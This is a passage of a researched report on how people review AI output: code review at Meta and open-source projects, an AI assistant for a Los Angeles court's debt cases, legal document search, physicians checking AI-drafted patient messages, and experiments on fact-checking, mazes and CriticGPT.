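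The experiment was small, its longest program had 528 lines, and GPT-4 is far weaker than current models. A modern AI reviewer would find more of the planted problems, which would bring human reviewers' results closer to those in the last column. The concern about attention would then apply to the rarer problems that the AI still missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI reviewers detect bugs, still cites this experiment as controlled evidence of how AI reviews affect the people who use them.

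Field studies differ on whether AI shortens code review. Yang and colleagues describe an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many of the AI's comments, but pull requests took longer on average to close. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant shortened the average review by 23%, though that figure measures only speed.

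### Meta's reviewers checked the AI's fixes

Reviewers at Meta responded to AI output by looking more carefully. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and writes a code change to resolve it. The pull request's author can then apply the fix with a click. The tool generally showed a fix only if it had passed Meta's automatic checks.

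In a randomized trial in October and November 2024, Meta showed fixes written by GPT-4o to both authors and reviewers in one group and showed none to the other. Pull requests in the group with fixes spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent over 5% more time looking at each one. Reviews took longer when more fixes were shown, even if the reviewer neither accepted nor rejected them. Engineers said they felt obliged to vet any AI code before approving the pull request.

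In a second trial, Meta collapsed the fixes for reviewers, who had to click to open them, but still showed them in full to authors. The slowdown disappeared. Authors applied about the same share of fixes as before, 10.5% compared with 10.7%.

Meta called these "safety trials", after the trials that check drugs for side effects, but the side effect it checked for was delay. Maddila and colleagues do not report how many of the fixes were wrong, or whether reviewers who read them stopped any bad ones. The author also had to look at each fix before applying it, so folding the fixes away may have removed a pointless second check, or it may equally have removed the more careful of the two. The break-even calculation needs both the minutes saved and the change in escaped errors. Meta measured only the minutes, so the trials can't establish whether the second design was better or only faster.

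The first trial does show that people don't automatically approve AI output. Each fix responded to something the reviewer had written, and most were short. This probably made checking feel like part of the reviewer's job, but it may not feel that way to someone with a long queue of other people's changes.

### Review in open-source AI projects

The one company that He and colleagues studied was unusually keen on AI. Bodkin and colleagues looked for similar changes in more than 2,000 open-source repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before programmers widely used AI agents, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026.

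Human review of ordinary pull requests remained common. About 80% of those without detectable AI use received a formal review from someone other than the author, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with detectable AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so a few prolific contributors probably caused it.

Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, a volume that suggests automation. The share of their pull requests with a human review fell from about half to below 30%. Among projects active throughout, the share fell only to about 40%, so part of the decline came from a change in which projects were in the data.

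By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines of AI-assisted code as they had written per 1,000 lines of code in early 2024. For code without detectable AI use, the figure was 46%. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's output of code grew to 2.83 times its earlier level. Multiplying 2.83 by 0.36 or 0.46 gives 1.0 or 1.3, which suggests that reviewers were writing at least as many comments as before but spreading them over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the growth and the comment rates come from different groups of pull requests, but it is consistent with the company that He and colleagues studied, where each reviewer's number of commented reviews stayed flat as the volume tripled.

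Fewer comments per line do not necessarily mean that reviewers pay proportionally less attention, because AI tools may write wordier code, which would lower the rate even if reviewers read just as carefully. Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end, which they treat as a minimum, so the group without detectable AI use surely contains some AI-written code.

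Review records are only an indirect sign of understanding, so Bodkin and colleagues propose testing it directly. In what they call a comprehension audit, an independent expert picks a piece of work and questions the people responsible for it, who must explain, without an AI's help, how it works and why they built it that way. If they cannot, they stop developing it until they can. A small sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail, auditing 17 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, since 0.75^17 is less than 0.01. The proposal is aimed at companies building the most advanced AI, and nobody has tried it yet.

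### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Their results give some support to both views of the lost scrutiny.

Of those who answered the question, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards larger matters, such as the design and purpose of a change, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said that AI had removed the small problems, so they could think about the big ones. Of those who had used AI in review, 78% thought it had made their reviews better and 68% thought it had made them faster.

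Reviewers also described having less choice about how thoroughly to review. Compared with before AI-assisted programming, 47% said they more often fell short of the thorough review they wanted to do, while 19% said this happened less often. Some 42% felt more pressure to review quickly, and 13% felt less. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Subtly wrong code had become more common according to 40% of respondents and less common according to 26%. One described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging it.

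Using AI to review code did not seem to relieve the pressure. People who used it had slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than people who didn't, most likely because overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to it. They may still be right that AI makes them faster, but programmers in METR's study believed the same and were wrong. More than half of the respondents said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

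The survey results on knowledge are mixed. Some 62% of respondents said that reviews now felt less like a chance to mentor the author, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee complained of passing feedback to AI models instead of teaching engineers. But respondents split almost evenly on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the code. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with strong feelings about review may have been the most likely to respond.

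*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. A common complaint was that code authors no longer understood what they submitted, and 49% of respondents said that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% disagreed. Reviewers used to check code less closely when a careful colleague had written it, but they can't rely on that when they don't know whether the colleague has read the code. Respondents did not reject AI-written changes as such, but they wanted a limited change with a stated reason, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning that the author skipped.

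Rahman and colleagues distinguish whether a change is correct from whether it is reviewable. A correct change with no explanation may still take an hour to confirm. A clear explanation makes errors quicker to find, so it should reduce both checking time and the number of errors that reviewers miss, as in Lijo's model. This assumes that the author understood the change and wrote the explanation themselves rather than leaving it to the AI.

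Newman and colleagues' respondents favoured similar remedies. The most popular was to expect authors to review their own code, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague to review it. The second was to give reviewers more information about what the author intended. Newman and colleagues caution that these are opinions about what helps, and that no one has measured the remedies' effect on errors. The respondents offered no remedy for over-reliance, although 46% said that after relying on AI they worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient.

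## Document review in courts, law firms and clinics

Programmers can run automatic tests on a code change that nobody has read closely, but a reviewer has to compare a debt claim or a doctor's letter with the evidence behind it. A few experiments in law have measured both how long this review takes and how many errors remain. Meta's trials of code review did not measure both.

### Four minutes per debt case

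If the defendant in a debt case doesn't respond, the company suing can ask the court for a default judgment, which grants the claim without a trial. The company may then be able to collect from the defendant's wages. Only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County respond, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). In the other cases, only the court checks the claim for faults. Its staff review as many as 30,000 default judgment requests a year. The researchers estimate that a court attorney spends about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of around 55 pages.

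Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and collects them itself. Law students checked every file against written guidelines, which took 14 minutes on average, and the researchers used the majority result of three independent checks. Of the claims, 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as missing the legal deadline for suing. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32%, the company should have had to correct its paperwork first. They estimate that there may be more than a thousand wrong judgments of this kind a year in Los Angeles alone.

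The court seems to have wrongly refused few claims. An audit of granted claims alone couldn't show this, but about half the sample came from requests for judgment, whether or not the court granted them. The court had refused none of those requests on the grounds that the audit covered, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Patent examiners also approved more applications when they had less time, but the audit didn't compare busy and quiet periods, so it can't show that time pressure caused the court's errors.

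### An assistant that quotes the file

Worledge and colleagues worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an AI assistant. For each requirement it goes through four steps:

1. Software converts the scanned file to text and retrieves the four or ten pages most likely to matter.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotes and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. The program looks for each quote in the original file and discards any it cannot find.
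4. The model marks the requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes a short explanation from the quotes that remain.

The reviewer can open each quote on its original page. The third step should stop the assistant from supporting a recommendation with an invented passage, but the assistant can still misread a real passage or miss a page that contradicts it.

To test the assistant, the researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training that a court attorney helped design. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Some saw the assistant's recommendations and quotes, while others had only the files and the same checklist of requirements. The analysis compares 204 case reviews with the assistant and 204 without it.

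| Average over seven requirements | Students alone | Students with the assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 88% | 94% | 93% |
| Time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds | – |

Worledge and colleagues report that students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster with the assistant. The share of decisions they got wrong fell by nearly half, from 11.6% to 6.3%, a larger improvement than the 6.0% figure suggests. Across seven requirements, the times add up to roughly 5.8 minutes per case without the assistant and 4.3 with it. Since the students were both faster and more accurate, there is no break-even cost to calculate.

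The assistant helped most when students had to search many pages for one fact. With it, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment. It barely changed how accurately they compared the amount requested with the amount in the original complaint.

### Which errors the assistant prevented

The next table shows separately how well the students stopped defective claims and how well they let good ones through. The counts of defective claims come from the percentages Worledge and colleagues report.

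| What the defect should lead to | Defective claims caught, without → with the assistant | Sound claims accepted, without → with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of judgment | 8 → 9 of 11 | 82% → 91% |
| A smaller judgment | 11 → 17 of 18 | 93% → 91% |
| Corrected paperwork | 38 → 39 of 44 | 69% → 82% |

Students working alone caught most defects but also rejected many sound claims. For the most serious defects, the assistant helped them catch one more bad claim and accept about 17 more good ones. That helps debt buyers but does little for defendants who should not have lost. The court's record suggests that it had the opposite problem and accepted too many bad claims, since it refused almost nothing. The clearest gain for defendants is in the second row, where students caught six more claims for too much money, though that result is based on only 18 cases.

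Worledge and colleagues suggest that the assistant could do little to help the students catch more defects because they already rejected claims readily. Court staff, who reject so few, might therefore gain more from it. That is plausible, but it assumes that staff miss defects because they can't find them in time. If they find the defects but think them too minor to matter, quotes from the file won't change their decisions.

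The researchers also looked for over-reliance, meaning that a student followed the assistant's wrong advice on a case that a student without it judged correctly. Students with the assistant corrected most of its mistakes, but generally did slightly worse on those cases than students who had not seen its advice. They gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. On six of the seven requirements, they were more accurate than both the assistant alone and students alone, which researchers call complementarity. But they beat the assistant by only about one percentage point on average, which could be due to chance. The students in the flight simulator improved on their aid's accuracy by a similarly small amount.

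### What a trial with students leaves open

The students were new to debt cases, while court attorneys often have months of practice and feedback from judges. The students also had more time and an explicit checklist, which isn't standard at the court. With four minutes per case, unaided reviewers would probably miss more, so the assistant's advantage might be larger. But hurried reviewers might also open fewer of the quotes and accept more of the wrong recommendations, as people did under time pressure in the experiment on prescribing for aliens.

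A single four-hour session can't show what happens after months in which the assistant is nearly always right. The trial also can't show how much the quotes contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without them. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court, which could show the effects of longer use.

The result will also depend on how the court uses the time it saves. Worledge and colleagues report that several of its judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence, which would take longer to apply. The court could use the saved time for that extra scrutiny. But collection cases are increasing, and debt buyers may use AI to file even more, so the court may need the time just to keep up.

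### Other experiments with law students

Some earlier legal experiments measured clear gains only in speed. Worledge and colleagues describe one by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz in which GPT-4 helped 59 law students draft much faster but had little or no effect on the quality of their work. In another, four software lawyers saved a lot of time checking dataset licences with an AI tool, but the researchers did not quantify the change in accuracy.

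Newer tools seem to improve legal work as well as speed it up. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned upper-level law students to complete legal tasks with Vincent AI, OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. Vincent AI bases its answers on legal sources it looks up, while o1-preview reasons at length before answering. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of between 50% and 130%.

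The model o1-preview deepened the legal analysis, while Vincent AI avoided adding hallucinations, which are invented material such as citations to cases that don't exist. Schwarcz and colleagues do not say the same of o1-preview, and they suggest that combining the two approaches would work better than using either alone. They note that the companies behind the tools gave participants free access but did not fund the trial. Both tools date from 2024, so the comparison is more informative about the two designs than about current products.

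The quality of a persuasive letter is harder to judge than whether a file proves a payment date. Graders in the Boston Consulting Group experiment gave AI-assisted memos higher marks even when the recommendation was wrong. The Los Angeles trial is stronger evidence of better judgment because its reviewers had right answers to find, although the students who established those answers sometimes disagreed.

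Nielsen and colleagues compared two kinds of help for reading legal complaints in an experiment with 206 law students (also described by Worledge and colleagues). AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, although the experiment may have missed a small rise in errors. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This is probably because highlights guide readers through the original text, whereas a summary adds to the reading for anyone who still plans to check the complaint.

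### Recall and precision

Lawyers also review documents in bulk. In an American lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the documents that bear on the dispute, and a large company may have to search a million files to find them. Two measures describe how well a search worked:

recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents,

precision = relevant documents found / all documents selected.

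Recall is the same as the hit rate in signal detection theory. A search that selects every document has perfect recall but very poor precision, and precision can be perfect with almost no recall if the search selects only a single relevant document.

Poor recall is harder to notice than poor precision, because reviewers read the irrelevant documents a search returns but not the relevant ones it misses. An article in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026) describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which experienced lawyers searched a large collection by keyword. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but had found about 20%.

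The same article, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, shows how a search can have poor recall even when few of the documents it rejects are relevant. Suppose that 100,000 of a million documents are relevant. A search selects 100,000 documents, of which 55% are relevant. The lawyers then sample the 900,000 it rejected and find that 5% of those are relevant. That amounts to 45,000 documents, so the search has missed almost half of the relevant ones.

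Measuring recall also takes a lot of reading when relevant documents are rare. In another of their examples, about 2% of 500,000 documents are relevant. Lawyers check 1,500 of the rejected documents and find ten relevant ones, but they can say with 95% confidence only that recall is between 41% and 83%.

In another article in the issue, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues measured both quantities for an AI tool that ran on GPT-4o. They took 1,600 emails and other documents from a finished case in which a company had answered a regulator's demand for records. Two lawyers who had led the original review split the documents and judged each one again, without deferring to the AI or the earlier reviewers. They found 559 to be relevant. The tool sorted the documents in about 35 minutes and labelled 368 of them "borderline".

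| Documents counted as selected | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Those the tool called relevant | 83.9% (469 of 559) | 84.7% (469 of 554) |
| Those and the borderline ones | 96.2% (538 of 559) | 58.4% (538 of 922) |

Lawyers commonly accept recall of 70% to 75% from older search software, so the tool did well even without the borderline documents. Including them adds 69 relevant documents and 299 irrelevant ones. As with the strict and lenient reviewers, whether to include them depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

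The recall figure leaves out about 6% of the documents, which Keeling and colleagues had set aside because they contained too little or too much text for the tool. The tool did much worse when relevance depended on information outside the text. For one topic limited to 2023, it found all 17 relevant documents but also selected 76 others, largely because it could not take the documents' dates into account. The researchers, who practise at a law firm that specialises in this kind of work, write that the tool found relevant documents about as well as the original human reviewers. But they give recall and precision only for the tool, so readers can't check the comparison.

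In Los Angeles, students working alone were right only 41% of the time when they rejected a claim over the date of the last payment. With the assistant, this precision rose to 57%, and recall rose from 91% to 97%. On the debtor's address, precision rose from 34% to 57%, while recall fell from 68% to 63%, a difference of one case.

### Doctors checking AI-drafted messages

Some clinics use AI to draft replies to the messages that patients send through online portals. A doctor reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. Biro and colleagues tested this process in a 2025 paper in npj Digital Medicine. According to a summary by PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics handled 18 simulated messages with AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained factual mistakes or potentially harmful omissions.

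*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error. Seven to nine sent the faulty draft unchanged, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. A clinic therefore could not have treated their edits as proof of careful review. Of all the participants, 75% considered the drafts safe and 80% agreed that they reduced mental workload.

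Every physician in the experiment worked from drafts, so it can't show whether they would have made fewer mistakes by writing the replies themselves. The drafts also probably contained more errors than drafts in ordinary use. But most participants missed each error, so the misses don't seem to come from one careless group. The physicians in Pakistan who received flawed diagnostic advice were similarly vulnerable despite their training.

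It isn't clear that AI-drafted replies to patients save clinics much time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of these drafts. In real clinics, staff used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts had lightened their work. Programmers in METR's study similarly felt that AI tools had helped them, although the tools had slowed them down.

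*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals at a large health system in New York City used 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted to patient messages. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff more to look at. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a larger analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the AI drafts often lacked clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work.

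### Wrong content and missing content

Biro and colleagues planted two kinds of error that need different checks. One is wrong content, such as a dose the doctor never prescribed, and the other is missing content that the reader needs, such as an allergy.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's rules on AI in court, explains why a missing case is harder to catch than a bad citation. A lawyer can look up a case that an AI-written brief cites and see whether it exists and supports the argument. But nothing in the brief shows that the AI left out a binding decision, so to find the omission, the lawyer has to repeat at least part of the research that the AI was supposed to do.

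Suppose an AI summarises a 55-page court file in ten statements, each with a page reference. Checking the statements means opening at most ten pages, but checking for important omissions means reading the other 45 as well. Better references make only the first check quicker, so in Lijo's model they would reduce the average time needed to find wrong content but not omissions. A reviewer who follows every reference and finds no mistakes may feel that the review is complete after reading less than a fifth of the file.

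In 2026, New York adopted a model rule that its judges may apply to filings written with AI. The rule requires filers to review these documents carefully and make sure they contain no fabricated cases or other fabricated material. Checking citations is a well-defined job that legal databases already support. But Williams also reports that a New York judge considers it a major problem that AI-written filings neglect binding appeal decisions. A lawyer could verify every citation in such a filing and still not notice that a binding decision is missing.

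Fluent writing makes missing content harder to notice. If someone tears a page out of a file, the page numbers show the gap, but a summary joins whatever remains into connected sentences. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges can detect what is missing from notes of medical consultations. In one example, they removed an important examination finding from the section where it belonged. The section still read normally, and the note's conclusion still referred to the finding.

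Wrong content in medical notes can be much easier to spot. In a related audit by the same team, two of three commercial systems wrote up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. A doctor who remembers the call can tell that this is false without checking a source.

Missing content is also common. Fox and colleagues report that it made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three published audits of AI-written medical notes. Clinicians leave things out too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two collections with transcripts of the consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies in the larger collection. This standard is strict, since a concise note can properly omit much of what a patient says, but the findings mean that a human-written note is not a reliable reference for judging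 an AI-written one.

Doctors' own reports probably undercount missing content, because doctors can report only the errors they notice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of the 141 who used AI note-taking said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. Some may have been right, but they couldn't judge omissions they hadn't noticed.

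### Checking against a list

A second AI could compare each note with the transcript, but Fox and colleagues found that AI judges have trouble with missing content too. They made pairs of medical notes that differed by only one flaw and asked AI judges to score them. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time, depending on how the researchers had set up the judge. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewording the instructions or having several judges vote did not solve the problem.

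Changing the task helped more. The AI listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. This replaced the vague question of whether anything was missing with specific ones, such as whether the note mentioned the patient's penicillin allergy. One version detected 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A cheaper version detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Both versions missed most of the flawed notes, and they had particular trouble when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another.

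The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught missing content about as often as factual mistakes, according to Fox and colleagues. Four errors are too few to show that people are equally good at catching both. But experienced doctors may notice omissions because they already know what a reply should include, such as when a patient with chest pain should call an ambulance. That knowledge helps less when the missing detail is only in the patient's records.

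The Los Angeles court could base its checklist on California law, which specifies what a debt buyer must prove. The assistant could therefore mark a requirement "Not Satisfied" when it found no evidence for it, which alerted reviewers to missing documents. Reviewers could also see from the checklist whether anyone had considered each requirement. However, a file may contain an unusual problem that no requirement on such a list mentions.

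Williams argues that recall and precision do not carry over from document searches to AI-written documents. A search covers a fixed set of files, each of which is relevant or not, but there is no fixed set of statements that a brief ought to contain. A list of required facts partly answers this objection, because a checker can count how many a document includes. But someone still has to read the source and decide what belongs on the list. When Fox and colleagues had two advanced AI models grade the importance of the same medical details, the models agreed barely more often than chance. Written grading rules improved agreement substantially, and two clinicians who applied the same rules to other findings never differed from the existing grades by more than one level.

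## Which forms of AI help improve human judgment

The Los Angeles trial did not show how much the assistant's quotes helped apart from its recommendations. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the two by showing groups of people different parts of the same AI fact-check and comparing how often each group reached the right answer.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth. They also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check sentences in five steps:

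1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Copy out the most relevant quotes word for word, with links.
4. Explain whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotes.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran this model 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

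The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Online workers who could search the web but had no AI help were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several unaided people was right 71.3% of the time.

Jain and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant could help people with sentences it judged less accurately than they did. They used ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without the AI, and each of the other nine saw a different selection from its output. The table shows how often individuals in three of the groups were right about the 280 sentences.

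| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

One chart caption in the paper gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the other results. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

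Search results with quotes were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. People given only these results didn't see the AI's verdict, but their accuracy improved when that verdict was right and didn't suffer when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict improved accuracy even more when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, however, the addition lowered accuracy far below the unaided level, even though people could still see the same quotes.

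Search results without selected quotes made no clear difference, and neither did two opposing write-ups on whether the sentence was accurate.

The quotes may look safer in this comparison than they would in general, because Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right. An AI can find good evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. If the quotes themselves had been misleading, the group that relied on them might have done worse too.

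Every form of help made people slower, including the one that improved their work the most. Search results alone took the longest, probably because people had the most text to read, and the quotes also added a good deal of time.

### Practice and majority votes

Jain and colleagues then combined AI and human verdicts, keeping the AI's verdict on the 1,638 sentences where it was more confident and using people's majority vote on the other 280. The combination was right 91.3% of the time when the voters saw the search results and quotes, and 89.3% when they voted unaided. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time.

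The two-point gain over unaided votes overstates what the quotes contributed. The unaided votes came from the study's first round, while the assisted votes came from a later round open to people who had already practised the task. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have raised the later score.

A third round compared people with similar experience. By then, unaided individuals judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, up from 67.3%, and the quotes no longer made a significant difference. The combination was right 90.3% of the time with unaided votes and 90.5% with assisted votes, a difference of about four sentences in 1,918. Showing practised people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0%.

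Voting by itself made a large difference. In the round that produced the 91.3%, individuals with the quotes were right 75.1% of the time on the 280 sentences, while their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. But voting also multiplies the work. People in that round rated about 15 sentences an hour, so five people rating all 280 sentences would spend about 93 hours to avoid 69 of the errors the AI would have made alone. That is roughly 80 minutes of work per avoided error, which is worthwhile only if a wrong label would later do more harm than losing that much time.

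### Making an answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation helps someone decide to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Many explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by listing the factors that counted most towards a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A judge can't verify that prediction just by knowing that age counted heavily.

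The paper's clearest example is a maze. If an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace settles where he was born. Highlighted phrases in a film review don't settle whether the review is favourable, because a reviewer can praise the special effects and still hate the film.

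Even a poor AI can be useful if people can easily verify its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person sorts images correctly 80% of the time and an AI only 10% of the time, but the AI's explanations let the person always tell when it is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and sorts the other images alone, which gives an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

Verification can often confirm an AI's answer but not disprove it. If an AI draws a route out of a maze and the route crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out, so the person has to start again. Fok and Weld also predict that drawing a route to one exit wouldn't help someone decide which of three exits is nearest, while drawing the shortest route to each would. A lawyer checking a brief for missing cases has a similar difficulty, because the brief shows only the cases it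 includes.

Fok and Weld list 29 tests of AI explanations from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided after the results were known which explanations allowed verification. For instance, two of the studies asked multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Fok and Weld count the explanations as verifiable only in the one that succeeded. That study let people question the AI, which may justify the distinction, but a stronger test would classify the explanations before anyone saw the results.

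### Experiments with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) directly varied how hard it was to check an AI's answer. They argue that people weigh the effort of solving a problem or checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

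In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate when they saw the route. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but did no better than showing the exit alone, presumably because they took so much effort to follow across the maze. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version.

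Offering people 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they got right also reduced over-reliance. This suggests that accepting wrong answers is partly a choice about effort, as it is in Lijo's model.

The mazes were an unusually favourable case, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. Real AI systems often give convincing reasons for wrong answers.

### How well the principle fits the fact-checking results

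Quotes save a fact-checker the work of finding the relevant passage, but a page of search results leaves most of that work to do. The principle therefore explains why quotes helped and search results didn't. It may also explain why people stopped benefiting once they had practice, since by then they could probably find good evidence quickly themselves.

Ease of checking doesn't explain the harm from verdicts as well. People who saw the AI's verdict had the same quotes as those who didn't, so they could check just as easily, yet they followed many more wrong answers. One likely reason is that a verdict lets people finish without checking. Reading the AI's reasoning may also feel like checking, even to people who never compare it with the quotes. A faulty argument about a quote can also be harder to spot than a line drawn through a wall.

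Money also had different effects in the two studies. Jain and colleagues offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided people's accuracy from about 61% to 67%, which was barely statistically significant. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided people with the same bonus. Incentives may reduce over-reliance only when extra effort is likely to expose the AI's mistake.

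The extra time people spent with the quotes is consistent with the principle. Making errors quicker to find can lead people to check for longer, as Lijo's formula shows. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and catching one saves 590 minutes. If an error takes 50 minutes to find on average, the best checking time is only 8.3 minutes, because any further checking would take more time than it is expected to save. If better evidence cuts the average to 20 minutes, the best checking time rises to 21.6 minutes, and the share of drafts with an undetected error falls from 8.5% to 3.4%.

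In the earlier worked example, finding an error already took only 5 minutes, and halving that reduced the time spent checking. The same kind of help can therefore save time in one job and add it in another. The students in Los Angeles had a single file to search, and the assistant made them faster, whereas DeepMind's fact-checkers had the whole web to search and no obvious place to stop.

### CriticGPT and the training of AI critics

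A critique also makes checking easier, because it points to a particular flaw and leaves the reviewer to decide whether the flaw is real. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique ChatGPT's code, hoping to help the people whose ratings it used to train ChatGPT.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of AI criticism that a person can easily check. A user asks for a program that opens files only from a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's address starts with those characters. CriticGPT objects that someone could get around this check with a similarly named folder. A programmer who overlooked the problem can confirm it in seconds, since "/safedir2" starts with the same characters.

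To train CriticGPT, OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly, much as developers train chatbots on human preferences.

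Planting the bugs made the critiques easier to rank. Someone judging a critique of ordinary code may not know whether the problems it lists are real or whether it has missed a worse one. A programmer who has planted a bug knows at least one problem a good critique must mention. Critics that OpenAI trained without planted bugs did much worse in its automated tests.

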